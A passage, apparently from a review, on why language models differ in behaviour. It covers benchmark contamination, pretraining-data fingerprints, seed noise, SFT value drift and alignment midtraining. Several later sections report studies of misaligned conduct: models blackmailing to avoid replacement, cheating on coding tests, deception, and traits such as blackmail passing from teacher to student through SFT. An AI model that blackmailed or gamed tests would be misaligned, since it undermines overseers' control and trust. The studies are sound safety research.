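| Larger difference in size, per standard deviation | −0.022 |
| Newer generation, for each model | +0.003 |
| Larger size, for each model | +0.001 |
| Mixture-of-experts design (only part of the network runs for each token) | No significant change |

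The regression predicts 54% agreement (0.398 + 0.066 + 0.076) for an otherwise average pair of models from the same company with the same architecture. It also predicts 54% for two models that share neither but are both two standard deviations more accurate than average. So high agreement between two strong models from rival companies is weak evidence that they share a training method.

It is unclear why accuracy matters so much. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that better models may be more likely to choose them. If so, two strong models could give the same wrong answer because of the question, even if their training had nothing in common.

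All the features together explain 34% of the variation in agreement (an R² of 0.34). Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on 71 models from a second leaderboard, where a shared company added only 0.022, and on 20 models that rated job applicants' résumés, where its effect was not statistically significant. Neither analysis includes architecture, because companies often keep it private for their commercial models.

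The word "architecture" is also misleading here. The appendix shows that it means the label Hugging Face uses for the code that loads a model, such as "Qwen2ForCausalLM" or "LlamaForCausalLM". Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, then kept those from major developers and up to five from each individual who had modified somebody else's model. Most of the resulting 349 models are not independent designs, and many are hobbyists' versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Two hobbyists who each adapt Qwen2.5 14B count as different companies with the same architecture, but their models also share a set of pretrained weights.

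The label is only a rough guide to a model's ancestry. DeepSeek's 67B chat model, four of the five Falcon3 models and the Yi models have the Llama label, although Meta trained none of them. Some adaptations of Microsoft's Phi-3 are labelled Mistral. InternLM2.5 20B has its own label in one version and the Llama label in another, which somebody had converted to Llama's format. The 0.076 therefore combines the effects of shared weights, shared pretraining data and shared code, and it does not isolate the effect of any design feature such as grouped-query attention.

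The training recipe is not among the predictors. Any effect it has is either in the unexplained part or mixed into "same company", since a company's models tend to have similar recipes. The list includes Tülu 3 70B after SFT, after DPO and in its final form, so the recipe's effect could be tested directly by comparing them, but Kim and colleagues did not report that comparison.

Each model appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the regression's very small margins of error probably understate the uncertainty. Models from different companies may also have an undisclosed connection. On the second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, compared with 97% for two Llama models known to be related. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the Google and Writer models.

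### Training data that resembles the test

Models can also differ because some were trained for the test. The familiar form of this problem is contamination, where the test questions themselves end up in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied a broader form, which they call training on the test task. Here a model is trained on the same kind of material as the test, such as multiple-choice questions, but not necessarily on any question from it. They do not consider this cheating. Developers have good reasons to prepare models for the tasks people will give them, but doing so distorts comparisons.

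They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, α is how fast they rise after that, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

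The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, so the newer models' advantage shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also produced a similar gap deliberately by fine-tuning older models on practice material and comparing them with the same models without it. Fine-tuning both groups on further practice material removed that gap.

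Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation. On two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but they did much better when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. On MMLU, the gap disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, so their higher scores do not necessarily reflect more knowledge.

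The adjustment also changed how whole model families compared. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but after the adjustment all three improved with computing power at about the same rate. Alibaba had included instruction data in Qwen 1.5's pretraining, so the family's lead did not come from a better architecture or recipe.

These results concern capability, but the same problem affects behavioural profiles. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention that smaller models tend to choose option A in multiple-choice questions regardless of its content. This could distort the results of a political questionnaire, just as a tendency to answer "yes" does.

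The practice has since become more deliberate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes scoring pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeping the best-matching 10% of the text. Contamination checks do not catch this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find copies and close paraphrases. Such a check protects against memorised answers, but a model can still practise the same kind of task. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats competition on benchmarks as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks give them no stable set of strategies, whereas tuning every model before the test gives exactly one, in which the ranking reflects underlying quality.

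Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied that remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, giving every model the same training before each test. They measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed in their rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

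Practice on a benchmark's type of task can also explain what looks like the effect of a recipe. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math 7B with versions that other researchers had trained to reason, some with SFT and some with RLVR. In published results, these versions beat the base by an average of 27 percentage points. They then briefly trained every model, including the base, with reinforcement learning, first on one solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions with the majority-vote reward from TTRL. After this training, the average gap almost disappeared.

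They conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's outputs, was an exception and kept its lead. The line between familiarity and reasoning is debatable, since the short course is itself a training recipe. But the experiment does establish that a short course that takes little compute improves the base model about as much as most of the elaborate recipes do.

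Researchers cannot use the same remedy for style, because giving every model the same training before measuring its hedging would tend to erase the difference they want to explain. Llama and Gemma, for example, became hard to tell apart after Sun and colleagues trained them on the same dialogues. For behavioural profiles, the control has to come from how the models were built.

### Designs that can identify a cause

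The table ranks the main research designs from the least to the most informative about why models differ.

| Design | Models compared | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Different pretraining, different recipes | That the models differ |
| Matched pair | One model before and after a known training step | Effect of that step on that base |
| Stage-by-stage checkpoints | One model saved after every stage | Effect of each stage, given the earlier ones |
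| Several recipes on one base | One base model, two or more recipes | Difference between the recipes on that base |
| Cross-tuning | Two base models, each fine-tuned on both datasets | Effects of the base and of the data, and their interaction |
| Training from scratch | Models that differ in one ingredient from the start | Effect of that ingredient, including pretraining data or architecture |

A matched pair of a base model and its instruction-tuned version is the easiest real control to obtain, because many developers release both. If model A hedged in 40% of its answers and its base in 10%, recipe 1 as a whole would have added 30 points. That still would not explain why A hedges more than B, since recipe 2 might have added just as much to the same base. Hedging is also hard to compare within the pair, because the base model needs a different kind of prompt, or added examples of questions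 and answers, and this change can affect hedging.

Checkpoints saved after every stage, such as those released for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, narrow down when a behaviour appeared. If hedging rises from 10% to 30% after SFT, to 38% after DPO and to 40% after RLVR, SFT looks like the main source, but DPO was applied to a model that had already had SFT and might have added more than 8 points if it had come first. Each stage also introduces both new data and a new algorithm, so the checkpoints cannot show which was responsible.

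Training one base model with several recipes fills the top row of the invented table and gives the 15-point difference directly. This works best when the recipes differ in only one way. The Qwen2.5-Math versions that Wang and Heckel compared came from separate research groups and differed in algorithm, data and amount of training. Such a comparison can show that one recipe beats another, but not which part of the recipe mattered or whether the result would hold on a different base.

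Cross-tuning can detect an interaction because it fills all four cells, but it needs a lot of data to do so reliably. With 200 independent replies from each of the four models, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 3 percentage points for the pretraining effect and 6 for the interaction. The 5-point pretraining effect in the example could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 replies per model, the standard errors fall to about 1.4 and 2.9 points, which is small enough to detect the pretraining effect but not to rule out a small interaction. The two cross-tuning experiments discussed later give conflicting results on whether the base or the fine-tuning data matters more. Two base models from different companies also differ in data, size, tokenizer and architecture, and cross-tuning gives only one figure for the combined effect of these differences.

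Released models differ in several ways at once, and only training from scratch can separate the effects of those differences. A researcher can pretrain two models on the same data with different attention designs, or with the same design on different data, and then apply one recipe to both. Several runs of each version, with different random starting weights, would show how much of the difference is due to chance. The cost restricts most such experiments to small models, whose behaviour may not carry over to large ones. Saved checkpoints from a single pretraining run, like those of OLMo-1B, are a cheaper way to study the effect of pretraining length, but they can't show the effect of architecture.

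## What pretraining data, model size and random seeds fix

Some research groups have trained small models from scratch, or changed the data used late in pretraining, to find out which behaviours exist before post-training.

### How a corpus produces habits

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average value of

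−log p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

For a given kind of context, this average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. If writers follow a certain kind of sentence with "but" 70% of the time and "however" 30% of the time, a model that has learned this well gives the two words probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. Sampling at random from those probabilities produces each word about as often as the writers used it.

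A model learns longer patterns the same way, such as how often medical pages tell readers to see a doctor, or which side of a dispute more pages take. A base model therefore hedges at some rate before anyone trains it on examples of good answers. The rate depends on the prompt, because forum posts and encyclopedia articles contain different amounts of hedging and the model learns both.

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained small models on 3.2 billion tokens each, using a different web dataset for each model. They calculated perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. A model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on new text from C4 and 54.8 on text from another dataset, DCLM-Baseline. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline had a perplexity of 41.2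 on C4 text and 32.3 on DCLM-Baseline text. Both datasets consist of pages from the same public web archive, Common Crawl, so differences in how their makers selected and processed pages were enough to produce models that predict text differently.

### Fingerprints of web datasets

Mansour and Heckel also tested whether a classifier could tell such datasets apart. For C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, whose makers had used similar filters, it identified the correct source 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Two machine-learning researchers studied samples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 100 new passages with 63% accuracy, compared with about 87% for the classifier and 50% by chance.

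Formatting was an important clue. Removing it lowered the classifier's accuracy on C4 and FineWeb to 72.4%, and using only counts of individual words gave 63.5%. When GPT-4o mini rewrote every passage, accuracy was still 79.5% to 83.2%, but it fell to 66.0% when the instructions also discouraged line breaks and lists. One cause of the formatting differences is that the software used to extract DCLM-Baseline's text from web pages often puts a blank line between sentences.

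Mansour and Heckel then looked for these fingerprints in text written by three base models. Falcon-7B was trained on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages. They prompted each model with a single token and collected 8,192 texts per model. A classifier trained only on the three datasets matched 89.15% of these texts to the dataset their model was trained on, compared with 89.76% of new passages from the datasets themselves.

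The three models came from different teams and differed in size, which would normally confound the comparison. But the classifier was not trained on any model-written text, so it could not have learned to recognise the quirks of a particular size or architecture. It must have relied on features that the models had learned from their datasets. The first token may also have helped a little, because Mansour and Heckel drew it from the opening tokens of each model's own training data.

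Models trained on several sources generated text resembling each source in roughly the proportions used in training. Mansour and Heckel classified text from two 1.3-billion-parameter models with public training mixtures, and their estimates were close to the true shares for most sources. The main error was confusing Common Crawl with C4, which overlap. These were all base models generating text freely, so the results describe models before post-training, and an assistant's replies may reflect the training mixture much less.

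### Differences that remain when the data is the same

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested whether pretraining data alone explains the differences between base models. They trained models on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, changing one thing at a time. They then prompted each model with the first 50 characters of web pages and collected up to a million continuations per model. They used two classifiers to tell the models' continuations apart. One used only token counts, and the other was a pretrained neural network that read the whole text.

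The first row of the table compares six public base models from different families, each with 7 billion parameters, so chance accuracy is 16.7%. Each other row compares three models, so chance is 33.3%. Because chance differs, the last column rescales the neural classifier's accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| What differs between the models | Word counts (%) | Neural classifier (%) | Rescaled |
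|---|---|---|---|
| Model family, including training data | 49.2 | 85.0 | 82 |
| Size: 0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters | 39.0 | 55.6 | 33 |
| Learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) | 39.4 | 49.4 | 24 |
| Random seed (initial weights and order of the data) | 44.5 | 46.1 | 19 |
| Weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights) | 37.9 | 43.0 | 15 |
| Initial weights only | 38.0 | 39.9 | 10 |
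| After SFT: order of the SFT data only | 39.9 | 40.3 | 10 |
| After SFT: pretrained weights only | 38.4 | 40.8 | 11 |

The classifiers beat chance in every row. Size had the largest effect among models trained on the same data, but models of different sizes can't start from the same weights, so this row also includes some effect of initialisation. The size result fits the earlier finding that four sizes of Qwen2.5 were hard, but not impossible, to tell apart. The learning-rate result may partly reflect differences in model quality, since the model with the lowest rate scored 46.4% on the HellaSwag test, while the other two scored 52.2% and 53.8%.

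Changing only the data order affected word counts about as much as changing the whole seed, so data order seems to affect word frequencies more than the initial weights do. Suzuki and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to cause practical problems.

They attribute most of the much larger difference between public model families to training data. The families also differ in other ways, but Mansour and Heckel's results make this explanation more convincing.

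The effect of the seed faded with longer training. When Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens, models with different initial weights or data order became harder to tell apart. Commercial models train on far more text, so the seed may affect what they write less, though its effect may not disappear completely. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SeedPrints* that a model's random initial weights make it favour certain tokens before any training, and they report that these biases remain measurable throughout training.

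SFT is much shorter than pretraining, so such differences have less time to fade. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one 1-billion-parameter model on the same instruction dataset, changing only the order of the examples, and the copies were distinguishable at 40.3%. They also fine-tuned three models with different pretrained weights on the same examples in the same order. These were distinguishable at 40.8%, so the shared SFT had not erased their differences.

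### What this noise floor means for claims about recipes

Two models made with different recipes usually also come from separate training runs, so they would differ somewhat even if the recipes were identical. Any claimed effect of a recipe has to exceed this run-to-run variation. The variation is too small to explain how a classifier identified five chat assistants with 97.1% accuracy, but it could plausibly explain a reported change of a few points in hedging.

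Suppose hedging rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs of the same recipe with different seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a 5-point difference would be weak evidence that two recipes differ. Collecting a million replies from each model would not help, because they would only measure the same two runs more precisely. Training four models with each recipe and comparing the averages would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 3 × √(2/4), or about 2.1 points.

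The 3 points are invented, and a researcher would need to measure the true figure for each trait. Suzuki and colleagues measured how recognisable the text is, not how much hedging, political stance or typical errors vary between seeds. Their accuracies also depend on the classifier and the number of texts. With six public families, accuracy rose steadily as the number of training texts per model grew from a thousand to a million, so studies with much smaller samples could get lower accuracies.

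### How much later training preserves

Researchers disagree about how much of what a model learns in pretraining survives post-training. The most direct tests concern misaligned behaviour, such as deception or resisting shutdown, that goes against what developers or users intend. Web text contains many stories and articles about misaligned AI systems. A model that has learned from them how an AI is expected to behave might behave that way when told it is an AI.

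In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, they removed most text about AI. For others, they added synthetic news articles, papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO.

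Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions that Tice and colleagues also used to generate the documents. The post-trained models had no system prompt (a standing instruction about how to behave).

| Pretraining data | Base model (%) | After SFT and DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 35 |
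| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 31 |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 51 | 27 |
| Misaligned-AI documents in midtraining only | 67 | 45 |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9 | 13 |
| Aligned-AI documents in midtraining only | 6 | 24 |

The documents had a large effect on the base models, and post-training removed about two-thirds of it. The difference between the aligned and misaligned versions fell from 61 percentage points to 20 in models trained on the documents only in midtraining, and from 42 to 14 in those trained on them throughout. Adding aligned-AI documents throughout also lowered the base model's misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents, so the model had not simply memorised particular scenarios.

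Training on bad examples did not always lead to worse behaviour. After post-training, the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a behaviour easier to correct later, but they trained only one model per condition, so chance is hard to rule out. The documents also barely changed the base models' scores on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion.

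OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the same idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. One version was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned-AI documents (about 340 million tokens), a second was trained on the same number of misaligned-AI documents, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

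| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | About 500 million tokens if in midtraining only, 5.5 billion if throughout | About 340 million tokens, between pretraining and post-training |
| Other text mixed in | Yes, about 99% | None |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | SFT and RLVR, with no safety training |
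| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

On Tice and colleagues' questions, OpenAI found that, as expected, the version trained on documents about aligned AI did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the questions with no matching documents.

The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. The chat tests included real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to elicit deception, and a scenario in which a model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The aligned version did better on the blackmail test and the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being, but the two scored about the same on the other chat tests. In the agent tests, which included coding tasks that a model could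 pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

Both versions trained on documents did at least as well as the third version on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment, from either side, may have made the subject more prominent to the model. But the third version had no extra training in place of the documents, so this comparison can't separate the effect of their subject from the effect of more training. A version trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would have helped separate the two.

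The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. After post-training, both found an effect on questions close to the documents, and only OpenAI tested behaviour far from them. Each of OpenAI's models took all three groups of tests after the same post-training, so post-training alone can't explain why the effect appeared in one group and not the others. Distance from the documents is the more likely reason. It is unclear whether RLVR also weakened the effect more than DPO would have, because the two experiments used different models and amounts of data.

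### How easily post-training overrides a learned preference

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the later training in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to jobs. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair-allocation rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the choices differed.

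After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air followed it in 90% of these cases. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. The version trained on documents about cost-cutting dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and a similar replacement reduced this to 46%. When the researchers asked the charter-trained models about their values in conversation, the versions with and without the 164 contrary examples endorsed the charter about equally often, so a questionnaire on stated values would not have detected the change in behaviour.

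The effect also depended on the training method used in the next stage. In a separate test with a Gemma 4 model, training on text about the charter raised the rate of charter-following choices over a control by 34 percentage points when the next stage was SFT, but by only 8 points when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and their invented task is much simpler than the choices a real assistant faces, so the exact figures may not carry over.

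These results suggest that behaviour learned in pretraining is most likely to survive when few post-training examples bear directly on it. Style is unlikely to survive, because every SFT example also shows the model how to phrase and lay out a reply. This would explain why Llama and Gemma became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Habits that few post-training examples demonstrate may last longer, and one of the cross-tuning experiments discussed later traces models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining.

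### Base models that have already seen instructions

All of this assumes a clear boundary between pretraining and post-training, which many developers no longer keep. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from three families. According to Xu, Google kept instruction data out of Gemma 2's pretraining, while Alibaba included it in Qwen2.5's and added SFT-quality data near the end.

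Xu studied the habit of explaining things by analogy. He recorded each model's internal activity on prompts that asked for an analogy and on prompts that asked for a literal explanation, and subtracted one average from the other. He then added the difference to the model's activity while it answered a literal prompt, to see whether it would use analogies. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and whether it addressed the question. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

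| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 2.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.53 |

Xu concludes that every base model has an internal direction for analogies, and that the more instruction data a model was trained on, the more this direction can influence its answers. The scores more strongly support a simpler conclusion, that Qwen2.5's base models can already answer questions to some extent and Gemma 2's can't. Gemma 2's base models scored only about 1.2 for addressing the question, so even with perfect ratings of 5 for analogy and fluency, the harmonic mean of the three ratings could not have exceeded 3 ÷ (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2), or about 2.4.

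Other evidence for Xu's gradient is mixed. He lists Llama 3.1 as having no instruction data in pretraining, like Gemma 2, yet its base model scored higher than any of Gemma 2's. He also measured the cosine similarity between the analogy vectors of each base model and its instruction-tuned version. As he expected, the highest values were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen2.5 pairs and 0.37 to 0.66 for the Gemma 2 pairs. But Llama's was 0.30, although its behaviour fell between that of the other two families. He studied only one rhetorical habit, so others, such as hedging, might behave differently.

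If a base model has already seen instruction data, a matched pair of base and post-trained models measures only part of that data's effect. Suppose two companies use the same instruction data, which raises hedging from 10% of replies to 30%. The first company uses all of it in post-training, so its base model hedges in 10% of replies and the comparison gives an effect of 20 points. The second puts part of it into pretraining, so its base model already hedges in 22% of replies and the comparison gives 8 points. The second company's post-training would look less than half as influential, even though both companies used the same data and ended with the same amount of hedging.

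If a base model and its instruction-tuned version differ only slightly in a behaviour, instruction data may have little effect on that behaviour, or the base model may already show much of the effect.

Researchers who want to measure the effect of instruction training have trouble finding a clean starting point. A base model like Gemma 2's was trained on little or no instruction data, but it answers questions so poorly that its hedging or opinions are hard to measure. Qwen2.5's base models are easier to question, partly because they have already had some of the training the researchers want to study.

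## What supervised fine-tuning sets and what it copies from other models

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of chosen responses. For a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

−log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

averaged over the examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as imitation of expert behaviour.

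### Why one response teaches several things at once

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer questions about town planning, and one training prompt is "Should a town ban cars from its centre?" The response opens with "That's a difficult question, and reasonable people disagree." It then mentions cleaner air and the risk that shops lose customers, each under a bold heading. The developer may care only about those two points, but the loss includes every token of the response, so training also makes the model better at predicting the non-committal opening and the bold headings.

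Tokens that a base model already predicts well change it least. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. A base model might give "air" a probability of 0.9 after "cleaner", for a push of 0.1, but give "That's" only 0.02 as the first word of the reply, for a push of 0.98. A model trained on a lot of text about towns can already predict much of the content, so tone and layout may make up a large part of what it learns from the example.

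As in pretraining, a well-trained model matches the frequencies in its data, so if 70% of the responses to contested questions take no side, it takes no side on about 70% of similar questions. This tendency can also spread to questions the dataset doesn't cover, because the same weights produce every answer.

### How the choice of dataset changes a model's stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured this effect on political and moral questions. They fine-tuned four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, on two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. They collected 550 test questions that call for a value judgement (for example, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"), 50 on each of eleven topics. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.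 Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

The researchers call the change in a stance's average probability its drift magnitude. The table lists the drift magnitude for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on immigration and the contents of each dataset.

| | WildChat | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 255,751 | 46,801 |
| Source of the prompts | Chatbot users | text-davinci-003, starting from 175 human-written examples |
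| Source of the answers | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 |
| Main stance in examples related to the test questions | Neutral (72.3%) | Supportive (67%) |
| Change in neutral stance on immigration | +0.38 | +0.01 |

With Alpaca, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15 instead. In both cases the model moved towards the most common stance in its training data. It moved early, reaching its peak neutrality on WildChat after about 9% of the training steps. The other base models and topics followed the same general pattern.

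Both runs used the same base model and training method, so the difference must come from the datasets. WildChat and Alpaca differ in their prompts, answers and number of examples, and any of these could be responsible. The "neutral" label also covers both refusals and balanced discussion. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals or close to it, while 38% discussed the question in a balanced way. A model trained on WildChat may therefore appear neutral mainly because it has learned to refuse.

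The researchers then continued training with preference optimisation on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tried DPO, its variant SimPO, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. They conclude that preference optimisation changes values little or not at all. That fits the UltraFeedback results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but it fits less well on climate action, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

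The preference data may explain why the changes were small. If the chosen and rejected answers are both neutral and the chosen one is only clearer or longer, the model learns almost nothing from the pair about which stance to take. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in both datasets differed little in stance.

To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers with a large difference in values. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They labelled the supporting answers as chosen in one version of the data and the opposing answers as chosen in the other. The table gives the change in the chosen stance on immigration for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

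| Earlier SFT data | Algorithm | Support chosen: change in support | Opposition chosen: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| WildChat | DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| WildChat | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | PPO | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| Alpaca | DPO | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Alpaca | SimPO | +0.06 | −0.02 |

Preference optimisation can change a model's stance a great deal when the preferred and rejected responses take different stances. Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT because its objective penalises moving far from the SFT model. The WildChat results fit this, but PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model by 0.37 towards opposition. The Alpaca figures need some caution because the paper prints identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, and one set is probably a copying error.

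### Gemini with and without its later training

The Value Drifts models are small and their training recipes are simple. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar comparison on commercial models in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team fine-tuned the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own SFT data, then compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

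The comparison covered four kinds of test:

- single-prompt dilemmas, in which another model judged whether Gemini made the wrong decision and whether it seemed aware of being in a test
- harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful, to measure unsafe answers and needless refusals
- a programming task that Gemini could cheat on instead of making its code faster
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, which other models checked for various behaviours

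The SFT-only and production versions of Gemini had "remarkably similar" scores across the tests, which the team had not expected. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour. It does not extend this claim to other model families, and it notes that future versions of Gemini may differ.

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post asked how the pretrained models behaved before SFT. Without those models' scores, the experiment can't show how much of the behaviour comes from SFT and how much from pretraining. Another commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. If so, a company that put more effort into that stage could get a different result. The tests also measured only safety, so the stages after SFT may still have changed Gemini's wording or hedging.

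Another complication is that "SFT-only" describes the algorithm applied to this model. It does not say how the SFT answers came into being.

### How SFT could carry the effects of reinforcement learning

If a model trained with reinforcement learning writes the SFT answers, a student model could learn some of the resulting habits by imitation. Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, tested whether traits pass from teacher to student this way.

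The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers. One set was Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set, so only the answers differed between runs. This removes the main ambiguity in the comparison of WildChat with Alpaca.

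Two of the three traits studied depended on which model wrote the training answers. These were date confusion, where the model doubts it is 2026 when asked to summarise a document from that year, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Both appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and disappeared with the original Olmo answers or with answers from Kimi or GLM. The third trait, expressing negative emotion after being told repeatedly that it was wrong, became weaker when the prompts changed but depended little on which model answered them.

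Deleting the suspected examples did not remove the traits, but replacing their answers did. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest eliminated date confusion, while dropping those prompts altogether did not. The same was true of blackmail when the replaced or dropped prompts were the 5% with an answer that involved role-play. The remaining Gemini answers were evidently enough to teach the trait unless other examples showed a different way to behave.

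Google DeepMind concludes that a developer could use reinforcement learning to give a teacher a behaviour and then pass it to later models through SFT. R1 had gone through reinforcement learning before it wrote answers for Olmo, so that training could influence a student that has had only SFT. But the experiment compared teachers that also differed in pretraining. A cleaner test would take one teacher before and after a single training stage and have both versions answer the same questions.

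Tang and Yen (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Imprinting*, though with a training step other than reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. Both copies then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept one correct answer per question from each copy, and this data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

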